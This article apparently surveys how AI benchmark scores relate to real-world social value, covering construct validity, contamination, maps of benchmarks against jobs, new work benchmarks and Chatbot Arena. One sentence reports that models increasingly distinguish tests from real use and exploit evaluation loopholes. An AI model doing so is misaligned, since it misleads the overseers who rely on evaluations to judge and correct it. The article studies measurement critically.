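# Benchmark scores and social value in the evaluation of AI

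## What a benchmark score measures and what social value would require

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. Benchmarks cover areas such as school mathematics, medical exams, programming and image recognition. Researchers publish papers reporting higher scores, companies cite scores in their announcements, and journalists use them to describe the field's progress. People outside the field mostly care about whether patients recover, whether pupils learn, and who bears the costs when a system goes wrong. A high score is some evidence about those things, but how much evidence varies widely from field to field.

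### How a benchmark is built

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets and a metric, adopted together by a community of researchers as a shared measure of some task or ability. Later writers borrow this definition more often than any other. The dataset holds the questions and the answers that count as correct. The metric turns a system's answers into a single number, and the system with the best current number is called the "state of the art".

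Benchmarking began in the 1960s, when buyers compared computers by their performance on standard tasks before choosing which to buy. In the 1980s DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a version for speech recognition and machine translation, with public training data, enrolled competitors and a referee who scored the entries. Researchers who had been getting results twice a year could now check an experiment every hour.

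GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems from 2021, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Reasoning cannot be observed directly, so annotators wrote short word problems, and an answer counts as right if it exactly matches the stored one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K to illustrate a scheme that fits any benchmark: a phenomenon (mathematical reasoning), a task that stands for it (the word problems), a metric (exact match) and a claim based on the score. Errors can enter between any of these steps. For example, a system may fail a problem because it misread the story or made an arithmetic error, and exact matching records both as failures of reasoning. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they have more reservations about citing it as evidence of logical reasoning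 in general.

The GSM8K score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of what one cares about. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability or outcome it is said to measure. It depends on the claim, so the same score can be a good proxy for one ability or outcome and a poor one for another.

Machine learning benchmarks are vulnerable to *contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates its score. School exams have a milder form of this problem. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) reduces benchmarking to one trick, which is to split the data in two, let developers do as they please with the training part, and rank their models on the test part. This works only if the test part stays out of training, but language models train on huge crawls of the internet, where test questions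 also appear. Bean and colleagues expect contamination even when developers act in good faith, and they note that models did markedly worse when other researchers gave them newly written problems like those in GSM8K.

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. This applies even to a clean test. Thousands of researchers try methods on the same test and keep those that raise the score, so the surviving methods suit the test better than the problem it represents. This can happen without cheating, although some developers have also gamed the rankings on public leaderboards.

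### From a score to a benefit

"Value" is ambiguous here because it doesn't specify who benefits. The *private value* of a system is what it is worth to those who sell it or pay for it. Its *social value* is the net change in people's welfare that it causes, compared with what would have happened without it, counting costs and effects on third parties. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British Treasury's manual for judging public spending, likewise treats social value as relating to the whole population, not to the government or taxpayers alone.

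Private and social value differ when a product has *externalities*, which are harms or benefits to people who neither buy nor sell it. A system that writes fake product reviews may benefit both the firm that buys it and the vendor, but it harms the shoppers it misleads. Externalities can also be positive. If a programmer uses an AI tool to repair a free software library, everyone who relies on the library benefits without having bought the tool.

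A score has to pass through several steps before it becomes social value:

1. **Test score.** The system does well on the benchmark, usually working alone and under test conditions.
2. **Performance on real tasks.** The ability carries over to work that nobody tidied up into a question with a stored answer. It may not. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the International AI Safety Report, add a newer worry, that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.
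3. **Better outcomes when people use the system.** A person with the system does better than the same person without it. People overrule correct answers and accept wrong ones, so a good system does not guarantee a good pair.
4. **Uptake.** Of the people offered the system, enough of them use it as intended.
5. **Net effect on everyone.** The gains to users exceed the costs, including costs to people who never touched the system.

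In *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook*, published by the Center for Global Development, Sheng Chia and Ohlenburg (2026) make a similar distinction for AI projects in poorer countries. They separate four questions: whether the model performs as intended, whether the product keeps its users, whether it changes what users think, feel and do, and whether people's lives improve in the way the project intended. They find that technical teams tend to work on product performance and often overlook impact. Commercial firms have their own reasons to track whether users stay, but a product can keep its users without benefiting them.

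A gain in an AI system's accuracy can produce a much smaller gain in the accuracy of its user's decisions. Suppose a person faces 1,000 decisions and, unaided, gets 70% of them right. The person consults an AI system on 200 of them, follows its answer in 100, and decides the other 100 as they would have without it. The system's accuracy therefore affects only 100 decisions. If the system is right 80% of the time, the person gets 80 of those right and 630 of the other 900, for a total of 710. With a better system that is right 90% of the time, the total is 720, so ten percentage points of extra accuracy in the system raise the person's overall accuracy by one point.

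In general, write *h* for the person's own accuracy, *a* for the system's, *c* for the share of decisions the person brings to it, and *f* for the share of those in which the person follows it. Then

overall accuracy = *h* + *c* × *f* × (*a* − *h*).

Any improvement in *a* is multiplied by *c* × *f*, which is one tenth here. The person could have reached the same 720 with the old model by consulting it on 40% of decisions instead of 20%. This dilution is one possible explanation for the weak link between benchmark scores and productivity statistics. The amount of dilution depends on how people use the system. *Augmentation* means helping a person do a task better, and *automation* means doing the task in the person's place. Under full automation, *c* and *f* both equal one, so the results reflect the full improvement in accuracy and all the remaining errors.

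The calculation assumes that the person and the system are each as accurate on the cases where the person follows the system's advice as on the other decisions. People probably don't consult an AI at random. If they bring it the cases they find hardest, their own accuracy there is below 70% and the system may help more than the formula suggests, unless those cases are hard for the system too. If the new model improved only on questions that nobody asks, the gain is zero. A person who can tell the system's good answers from its bad ones will do better than the formula suggests. The one-point figure therefore illustrates a mechanism and is not an estimate for any actual product. It also covers only the number of correct decisions, not what they are worth or to whom.

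### Measuring the difference a system makes

Mondal and Bhardwaj, two computer scientists at the University of Maryland, want evaluation to start from the user's end. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, define the utility of a system as a person's capability after using it minus that person's capability before:

*U* = *C*(after) − *C*(before).

Capability here is a list of indicators, such as the quality of decisions or how much a learner retains, for a particular person with a particular goal, in a particular setting and at a particular time. The indicators are kept separate because a total would hide differences between them. *U* measures assistance when the baseline is what the same person could do unaided at that moment, and lasting change when the baseline is what the person could do before ever using the system. A pupil who solves more problems with a chatbot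 open and fewer once it is closed has a positive *U* on the first baseline and, quite possibly, a negative one on the second.

Simply subtracting outcomes before a system was introduced from outcomes afterwards credits the system with changes that would have happened anyway, such as what pupils learn over any school year. The usual solution is a *randomised trial*, a study that assigns people by chance to have or not have the system. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* explains that chance assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the system, so the difference in outcomes can be attributed to it. Because software is easy to switch on for some people and not for others, officials can also randomise when people get access, or who receives training and encouragement to use it. The guidance treats technical benchmarking as a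 separate activity that is useful but no substitute for impact evaluation, and its July 2025 version reports that few impact evaluations of AI had yet taken place. However, the model may go out of date during a trial, and an ordinary trial follows only the people enrolled in it, so it can miss externalities entirely.

Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare, software engineering and law, and sorted the differences between benchmark scores and utility into three types.

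*Proxy displacement* happens when people treat a convenient metric as the goal. In one case, an algorithm selected patients for care by their expected cost to an insurer rather than by how ill they were, and it enrolled too few Black patients.

*Temporal collapse* means mistaking how well someone performs while using AI for lasting ability. A student using AI may finish an assignment faster but retain less of it.

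*Distributional concealment* occurs when an average hides failures. In the paper's hypothetical example, a coding assistant has an 89% test score and yields 32% faster completion of work items, but its utility is +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review. A purchasing department looking only at the 89% would miss these differences.

Twenty-eight cases are enough to show that each kind of failure occurs, but not how often. Because they are a collection of troubled deployments, they also can't show how often a high score did come with a real benefit. Of the objections the paper considers, the most natural is that the field needs better benchmarks. The paper agrees in part, but replies that a harder test would not make cost a measure of medical need, or show in a single session what a person will remember in three months. Another objection is that long studies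 cost too much. The paper proposes simulated users as a cheaper substitute, but concedes that a simulator may have the same blind spots as the system being tested unless it is first calibrated against data from real deployments.

They conclude that where the stakes are more than trivial, benchmark performance is "necessary but not sufficient evidence of utility". The 1,000-decision example supports the "necessary" part, since following the system helps only if *a* exceeds *h*. This still differs from social value because capability is not the same as welfare. For example, a person who forgets how to do long division after buying a calculator has lost a capability but may be no worse off.

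### The evidence on construct validity

In 2021, before chatbots were a mass product, Raji and colleagues argued that existing benchmarks measure poorly what their makers intend. Their paper takes its title from a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world and finds rooms such as the Carrot Room. They argued that the field made a similar claim when it treated ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a suite of language tests, as measures of general visual and linguistic understanding. GLUE's creators chose its tasks from 30 proposals by colleagues, partly for their licensing and file formats. About 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States and about 1% from China. Raji and colleagues don't deny that benchmarks are useful, but they want them tied to concrete, well-defined tasks.

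The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff has pointed out that 80% accuracy might satisfy a botanist sorting irises, but even 99% may not be enough for someone deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat. Because the same percentage can mean different things on different tests, averaging them reveals little about how much good or harm a system would do.

Criticism of this sort accumulated, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) gathers around 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the limits of benchmarking. Bean and colleagues supplied the count that this literature lacked. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search, then to 522 with a language model that they had checked against human judgements on 50 articles. Twenty-nine expert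 reviewers read the 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. The reviewers answered a fixed set of questions about each.

- 78.2% of the articles defined what they meant to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested: the concept had many possible meanings, or no clear one.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. 40.7% used artificial ones at least in part.
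- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. In the rest, a reader cannot easily tell a real lead from luck.
- 53.4% presented some evidence that the benchmark was valid.

The validity figure is arguably too high, since authors could get credit for explaining why their design captured what users want. The decimals also suggest more precision than the method has, because two reviewers read 46 of the articles and their agreement was only moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect). The sample also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review. Still, after any plausible correction, most tests would be some distance from real work and few would come with error bars.

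Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested the validity of benchmarks by comparing their scores. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks for technical reasons, and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Two tests of the same ability should rank models similarly, and more similarly than two tests of different abilities do. Capability benchmarks mostly failed to meet this standard. Tests of "reasoning" agreed with tests of "knowledge" about as well as with each other. Safety tests with the same label, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, often agreed weakly or not at all. In one analysis, a shared answer format predicted agreement between two tests about twice as strongly as a shared subject.

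Some of these results may have innocent explanations. A general ability, which the study did not factor out, may underlie both reasoning and knowledge, and "bias" may really be several unrelated things. The results for a bias test called BBQ are harder to excuse. One question asks which of two gym-goers, a man and a woman, is strong, when the text gives no way of knowing. If a model picks the man, its answer may reflect a stereotype or just poor reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracks scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests. BBQ is also often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model, so a buyer who treats it as a measure of fairness may be relying on something closer to a measure of general competence.

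### Why flawed benchmarks drove progress anyway

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts nearly all of this. In an essay that the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems published under the same title as the book, Hardt goes through the usual complaints, from gaming to exploited annotators, and comments, "All of this is true." Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and sees a need to explain why the field advanced by competing on them, even though this broke the rules of statistics, under which the test set should be locked away.

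Part of Hardt's explanation is that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even when scores do not. A model's accuracy on one set of images is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one. But the order of models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, largely matches their order on ImageNet, and the order on ImageNet carries over to many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make it. When they retrained the main model designs of the period on ImageNot from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

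That is a good defence of benchmarks as a way of choosing between methods. It is less useful for estimating a benefit, which requires knowing how accurate a system will be in use (the *a* in the formula). Knowing that the system beats its rivals helps little with this. By "worked" Hardt means that machine learning improved, which does not establish how the improvement affected people.

Hardt also thinks the old stability is failing. Nobody outside a company knows what data its language model was trained on, so a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task data before comparing them. Rankings that combine many tasks have a different weakness, which is that adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. So the evidence from ImageNet supports the benchmarks of the 2010s better than the ones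 companies quote now.

### When a score becomes an objective

A *de facto objective* is a quantity that steers development in practice, whatever the developers say their goal is. Three tests help distinguish it from a number that people merely report.

A system rewarded in training for raising some quantity will learn to raise it, along with whatever happens to go with it. Benchmarks seldom enter training directly, since that would be contamination, but they more often influence it indirectly. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a widespread suspicion that developers choose training examples to resemble the questions on a popular coding test, with effects much like memorisation.

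**Does release depend on the score?** A score in a launch announcement doesn't show that it does, because the company may have picked flattering numbers after deciding to launch. Better evidence would be a case where managers released a product or held it back because of its score. Regulators can also make release depend on scores. Branford and Kraft read the European Union's AI Act as making market access for high-risk systems depend on benchmarks of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

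The case for benchmarks is strongest on whether money and careers follow the scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes beating the state of the art as the "iron rule" of machine learning, the main way to justify a new method. Branford and Kraft write that the winners gain citations, downloads, recognition and public trust. Hardt notes that chief executives now read out their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, to shareholders. Funding for the whole field has also moved with scores. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a 1987 DARPA speech test, on which the best AI could not outperform simple statistical methods, helped bring on a long shortage of funding and interest, and how a neural network's victory on ImageNet in 2012 helped end it.

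## Which kinds of work AI benchmarks test and which they leave out

If money and careers follow scores, it matters which activities are scored. A company that wants its system to fix software bugs can pick from many public tests and learn quickly whether a change helped, but one that wants its system to help run a nursing home would probably have to write its own test. Two studies in 2026 tried to map benchmarks onto American jobs. Both found few or no tests for large parts of the economy, though they explain the pattern differently.

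### Two maps of benchmarks and jobs

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, collected 43 benchmarks for *agents*, AI systems that carry out a task step by step in an environment such as a web browser or a desktop computer. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks. To find out which jobs these tasks resemble, they had a language model mark every kind of work and every skill each task involved, using O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the duties and skills of each occupation. For instance, a task about adjusting journal entries belongs under accountants, in the business and finance family.

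Many tasks within a benchmark are alike, so the study added tasks in batches of five until new ones stopped widening the coverage, which left 10,288 tasks to map. Two human annotators checked a sample of 90 and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

Computing and mathematics employ 7.6% of American workers by Wang and colleagues' count, but they accounted for by far the largest share of the benchmark tasks. Programming made up most of that share. Software agents can't do physical work, which could explain part of the imbalance. However, Wang and colleagues also had a model sort each occupation's duties into digital and physical ones, and some highly digital fields barely appear in the benchmarks. Management, for example, is 88% digital but supplies 1.4% of the benchmark examples.

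Adding more tasks to a benchmark does little to widen the range of work it tests. WebShop, a test of online shopping with 12,251 tasks, includes work from 8.7% of the job categories, while GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, includes work from 47.8% with 220 tasks. Benchmark tasks also tend to be simpler than the jobs they come from. More than a quarter need only one skill, and outside computing, business and office work, hardly any take more than six steps.

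Benchmark tasks also concentrate on two of the 41 detailed skills in the catalogue, getting information and working with computers, and rarely involve dealing with other people. The two skills make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, weighted by how much each skill matters in each job. Wang and colleagues stress how small these shares are, but they are ordinary, since an even split across 41 skills would give each about 2.4%. The tests are unbalanced because they neglect other skills, not because the two they favour are rare.

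Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with human experts and evaluations, published the second map, *A benchmark map of the US economy*, in October 2026. It uses Wang and colleagues' tagging method but starts from 29 benchmarks. Mercor chose tests that resemble real work, require the system to act and not just advise, and leave the best models room to improve. It also limited the number from any one job family, because software and research dominate the popular tests. Mercor counts a duty as covered if at least five benchmark prompts match it.

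By that rule, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 duties, or about 5%. Of the 923 occupations, 208 include at least one covered duty, and six of the 22 job families include none. Mercor concludes from separate estimates of how workers divide their time that 90% of American working hours go to duties with little or no coverage.

| Field | Digital share of the work (Wang and colleagues) | Share of benchmark examples (Wang and colleagues) | Occupations with a covered duty (Mercor) |
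|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% | 21 of 56 |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% | 5 of 7 |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% | 19 of 56 |

The two results for legal work are compatible because they use different counting rules. Legal tasks are a very small share of everything Wang and colleagues collected, whereas Mercor counts an occupation as soon as one of its duties has five prompts. Lawyers have 22 listed duties, so most of a lawyer's job could go untested and the occupation would still count. The figure of 208 occupations therefore overstates how much work the benchmarks test, and the 5% of duties is a better measure.

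Mercor calls its results provisional. If its list of benchmarks is incomplete, it understates coverage, and the company says it is hard to tell by how much. The limit per job family understates the coverage of software, and leaving out tests that models have already mastered understates the coverage of easier duties. All of these make the gaps look larger, and Mercor has a commercial interest in finding gaps. Its own APEX benchmarks are among the 29, it hopes to "help fill" what is missing, and The Information has reported that its fast growth relies on the biggest AI companies, which are likely buyers of new tests. Wang and colleagues, who work at universities, found a similar imbalance, so the general pattern probably doesn't depend on Mercor's interests, but the 90% figure deserves less trust.

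The imbalance's effect on development is harder to determine. Wang and colleagues call benchmarks "a primary driver of agent development", but they assume this rather than show it. Both maps count mostly public tests, although companies also test in private, and neither measures research budgets. Public results still matter to companies. Baack et al. (2026) note that developers feature them in press releases, blogs and technical documents with each new model. Both maps also start from a catalogue of paid occupations, so they leave out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own parents.

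### Convenience or market size

Wang and colleagues think that researchers test what is convenient to test. A programming task is easy to write down, and a computer can check the result by running the code. The commentator Michael Parekh (2026) makes the same distinction in the AI market, writing that coding "checks itself" and that other office work has no comparable test. Management and legal work often have vague goals, and it may take years to find out whether a contract was well drafted.

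Money also seems to affect which duties benchmarks cover. After allowing for how exposed a duty is to AI, Mercor estimated that it is more likely to be covered if its occupation's total annual pay is higher. Lawyers' AI-exposed duties, for example, have heavy coverage, while the similarly exposed duties of legal secretaries and court clerks have almost none. Convenience doesn't explain this difference well, since a clerk's filing is hardly more difficult to check than a lawyer's brief.

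However, Mercor's selection rule may have produced part of the result. The company prioritized economically valuable tasks when it chose the 29 benchmarks, so coverage would probably rise with pay to some extent whatever the rest of the field was doing. Management is also a problem for the money explanation. It is one of the most valuable fields in the economy and most of its work is digital, yet Wang and colleagues found very little testing there.

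Both explanations may be right about different choices. Which fields get tests may depend on whether anyone can write checkable tasks for them, and which jobs within those fields come first may depend on the size of the market. The maps can't show whether this is so, because they record which benchmarks exist but not why people built them.

Neither convenience nor total pay measures social value. Wang and colleagues point out that personal care is also underexplored, and a carer's low wage is a poor measure of what the care is worth to the person who receives it. A set of benchmarks that matched employment exactly would not solve the problem either, because the jobs with the most workers are not necessarily the ones where AI could do the most good.

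Even before agents existed, researchers seldom had to argue for a project's social value. Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences and found that only 15% connected the project to a need in society and 1% discussed possible harm. Researchers mostly justified their work by qualities such as performance, efficiency and novelty. Some may have thought the benefit too obvious to mention, and the most cited papers are not typical. Still, a paper could become one of the most influential in the field without saying who would benefit. The review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* found that cultural, commercial and competitive pressures shape benchmarking.

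### A benchmark that selects for commercial value

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, chose the fields for its GDPx benchmark by how much impact it expects the best models to have in them. The firm argues in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) that many tasks already can't justify the price of the most expensive models, so anyone who wants to track those models should look at these fields. GDPx therefore leaves out government and real estate. Its 206 tasks come from 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, law, quantitative trading and research on improving AI itself. The firm criticises GDPval and similar tests for picking fields by their share of economic output or from the Labor Department's catalogue.

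GDPx is a hard test. When it came out on November 1, 2026, the best model scored 12%. By late November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%.

This selection makes sense for its stated purpose, because a test full of tasks that a cheap model can do would reveal little about an expensive one. But customers will pay for private value, which sometimes coincides with social value, as when a new material benefits people who never paid for the model that helped to find it. The overlap is weaker in quantitative trading, because much of one firm's profit comes at the expense of others.

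GDPx also shows that a safeguard can lower a score. Some models have safety filters that block certain requests in cybersecurity, biology and *alignment*, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Kan and colleagues say that the filters lower the overall scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so they also publish a ranking without those three fields. They think either ranking is defensible, because the filters make a model less useful to a customer but it seems unfair to count a refusal against a model's intelligence. Neither ranking gives credit for a filter that stops someone from developing a biological weapon, although the benefit to third parties could far exceed the customer's loss.

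### Whether software skill carries over

Wang and colleagues raise the main objection to the concern that benchmarks are mostly about code. People use software in nearly every field, so an agent that programs well may speed up other work too. For example, an agent never tested on logistics could still write the program that plans deliveries. If programming skill carries over well enough, the focus on code matters less.

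There is some evidence of broad progress. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), at MIT FutureTech, asked whether AI improves in sudden surges on a few tasks or more gradually across many. They took more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the Labor Department's catalogue and collected over 17,000 evaluations from workers in the relevant jobs. They found little sign of surges, and performance was already high and improving rapidly across a wide range of tasks. So progress has not been limited to software, which counts against the view that agents improve only at what the public benchmarks test.

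This doesn't show that programming skill caused the improvement. Developers may also have trained their models on other kinds of work, using private tests that neither map includes. The study also covers only tasks a model can do in text, so it leaves out most of the contact with other people that agent benchmarks miss too.

The GDPx results suggest that a model that is strong in one field may not be strong in another. GPT-6.2 Astra leads the overall ranking, but SemiAnalysis calls it bad at software engineering. If that is right, a programming test could also mislead someone choosing a model for legal work. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that general software tests don't capture the particulars of many other fields.

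The economist Joshua Gans argues in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that a single score conceals the targeted improvements that would be most valuable in a given organisation's workflow. Gans proposes that providers report performance by category of task, so that each organisation can weight the results by the work it does. This would help a hospital or a law firm choose among existing models, but it would not produce a score for work that nobody has tested.

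### Replacing people or helping them

The two maps use existing human duties as the standard and show how many of them have a test. In a 2022 essay, *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson objects to the goal of imitating humans. The title refers to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation.

Brynjolfsson argues that machines that copy what workers do can replace them, which weakens workers' bargaining power and directs the gains to those who own the machines. Machines that let people do something new make their work more valuable. He also argues that copying existing work limits the total gains. Automating every job in ancient Greece would have made clay pots very cheap, but it wouldn't have given anyone a vaccine.

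Brynjolfsson accepts that automation can be useful but argues that society rewards it too much. Researchers like human performance as a target because it is ready-made. Managers find it easier to put a machine into an existing job than to reorganise the work around the machine. Tax systems often favour investing in machines over employing people.

The economist Daron Acemoglu also wants AI research to follow more varied paths. An article from the Rotman School of Management gives his example of education, where current development leans towards automated grading and online resources that take over core teaching tasks. The same technology could help teachers adapt their material to different students during a lesson.

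Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, have replied that automating one person's skill often augments someone else. Satellite navigation did what London taxi drivers had spent years learning to do, which hurt those drivers but enabled many other people to earn money by driving. Automating a scarce, well-paid skill may therefore reduce inequality. The distinction between automating and augmenting is also hard to draw because, as Wang and colleagues observe, an agent can fully automate a narrow task, such as programming a sorting method, while only assisting with the larger one, such as preparing a lecture about it.

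These replies are good reasons not to treat automation as bad in itself. They also leave out customers, who may gain most from replacement. Someone who can't afford a lawyer could be better served by an adequate automated one than by a tool that makes lawyers more productive. But the replies don't address a narrower complaint about measurement. Most benchmarks test a system by itself, so developers who compete on them get no reward for making it better at helping someone.

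In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt therefore proposes "centaur evaluations", named after the chess term for a team of a human and a computer, in which people and AI systems solve tasks together. Haupt expects such tests to steer development towards AI that augments people, and says they let researchers measure helpfulness directly.

### Testing the work that people want to hand over

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated the duties of their own occupations from 1 to 5 by how much they would like AI to take them over. The researchers kept occupations with an average rating above 3, ranked these by total wages, and retained duties that a computer could handle and a grader could check. With experts from the relevant fields, they turned the duties into 130 tasks across 35 occupations.

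Checking facts against source material stood out among reporters' duties. In GDPval, a reporter edits a story from a pre-assembled packet of sources. The JobBench task requires the agent to compare water-quality data, official guidance and health surveillance records from several years, find where readings exceeded the limits, and identify the communities at high risk. Some of the tasks include conflicting sources.

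The grading is strict. Each task has about 36 yes-or-no checks on average, grouped into chains that follow the steps of an expert's reasoning, and an agent gets credit for a chain only if it passes every check in it. The score for a task is

*s* = (total weight of the chains passed in full) ÷ (total weight of all chains).

Suppose a task has two chains of equal weight with five checks each. An agent that passes nine of the ten checks scores 50%, not 90%. Li and colleagues tested 36 combinations of model and software. The best, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, scored 45.9% on the harder half of the tasks, at a time when leading models already scored above 70 on GDPval. Because of the grading, the 45.9% doesn't mean that more than half of the work was wrong. Several newer models have come out since.

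The same results are relevant to whether software skill carries over to other kinds of work. Opus 4.7 scored 39.2% on tasks in computing, the field with the most benchmarks, compared with 47.8% on administrative work and 64.2% in the arts. These scores are consistent with software skill transferring well, but the computing tasks may have been harder.

JobBench chooses its tasks differently from other benchmarks, but not as differently as its aims suggest. It ranks occupations by total wages, which still favors large markets, and requires work that a grader can check, which still favors convenience. It also kept a task only if the agents, over repeated attempts, had between them passed more than 90% of its chains, which excludes work that is beyond every current agent.

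Li and colleagues say that progress on JobBench will raise workers' satisfaction and productivity together. This is plausible, but the benchmark measures neither, since the agent does the whole task alone. It tests whether AI can automate duties that workers would be glad to lose. Automating them may well improve workers' jobs, but it could also let employers manage with fewer workers. The survey behind JobBench also complicates the claim, because workers generally wanted to keep more control and many tasks called for an equal partnership with the AI, according to the Stanford SALT Lab.

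### Scoring help separately

*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the models that do a job best are also the best at helping someone else do it. It used seven tasks modelled on real work, each run in two ways. For automation, a model produced the finished work itself. For augmentation, the model wrote guidance for a weaker model, which then produced the work. The weaker model was the same in every case, so differences in its output reflected the guidance. A panel of language models compared the results in pairs without knowing where they came from, and the whole procedure ran ten times.

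The two rankings were only modestly correlated. On five of the seven tasks, different models ranked first for automation and augmentation. On three tasks, the worker did better without help than with guidance from any model, and only one model's guidance improved the worker's results on average.

These results matter to anyone who chooses an assistant by its rank on an ordinary benchmark. If they hold for people, competition on automation scores may select models that are worse at helping than others already available. They may not hold, because a weak model may follow poor advice that a person would ignore, or fail to use good advice that a person would understand. A person can also ask questions, whereas in this study the assistant supplied written guidance. Wongchamcharoen and colleagues have good evidence that doing and helping are separate abilities in language models, but much weaker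 evidence of how large the difference is in an office. Seven tasks are also too few to represent the economy.

*CentaurEval* is a coding benchmark that includes human participants. Its problems, generated from 45 templates, are meant to be too hard for a person or a model alone but solvable by the two together. Because the problems are designed to require cooperation, the results can't be used to estimate how often cooperation matters in ordinary programming.

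Testing with people is less convenient and costs more than running a model overnight. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which is still preparing its own tests, suggests using paid online participants, public competitions for human-AI teams, and A/B tests, in which a company gives different models to different users and compares the outcomes. Of these, A/B tests come closest to measuring a benefit because they can record what happens when people do their actual jobs, but they need the cooperation of the companies whose products people use.

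## Chatbot Arena and the competition for a public ranking

Tests with people are usually expensive, but the public website Chatbot Arena doesn't pay its judges. Visitors use the latest AI models for free and vote on the answers, and the votes produce a ranking that AI companies quote in their announcements. The site started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A company now runs it and has renamed it twice, first to LMArena and then to Arena.

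### From votes to a rating

A visitor types a question and gets answers from two models, shown only as A and B. The visitor can ask follow-up questions before choosing A or B, calling it a tie, or rating both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, prevents people from judging a model by its reputation.

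The percentage of battles a model wins would be a poor score, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sport and online games. It gives every AI model a rating and chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes at once. If A has the rating *R*(A) and B has *R*(B), then

probability that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*(B) − *R*(A)) ÷ 400)).

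A model's expected win rate is 50% against an opponent with the same rating and 64% against one rated 100 points lower. Two models can be compared even if they were never matched directly, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them. Because the ratings are relative, a high rating means that people prefer a model's answers to its rivals' answers, which doesn't guarantee that the answers are good.

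Visitors bring their own questions, so unlike a fixed test, this design has no stored list of answers to leak into training data. After 240,000 votes, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the crowd agreed well with expert raters.

### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download, and it appeared in second place on the leaderboard. The programmer Simon Willison reported the placing in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added a correction that Meta's announcement credited the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version", which was not the released model.

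The operators then published more than 2,000 of the battles. According to The Decoder (2025), the experimental version had won votes with long, heavily formatted answers and frequent emojis. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the operators said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. AINews reported that Meta described the model as "a chat optimized version we experimented with". When the operators ranked the downloadable version, it came 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

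The same public judged both versions, so most of the drop probably reflects tuning for the vote. The released model wasn't bad by other standards. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th on an index that combines many benchmarks, out of the 101 models the research group was tracking at the time. The episode is good evidence that the ranking influenced what Meta built for the Arena, but weaker evidence that it influenced Meta's products, since people who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

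### Private testing

Meta had tried many versions on the site before that launch. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined data from several sources, covering 2 million battles and 243 models. Between January and March 2025, they found 27 unreleased models from Meta on the main leaderboard and 16 more on a separate one for images. They found ten from Google and none from academic labs. The models were anonymous, so the researchers identified them by asking each one who had made it, a method that can produce mistakes.

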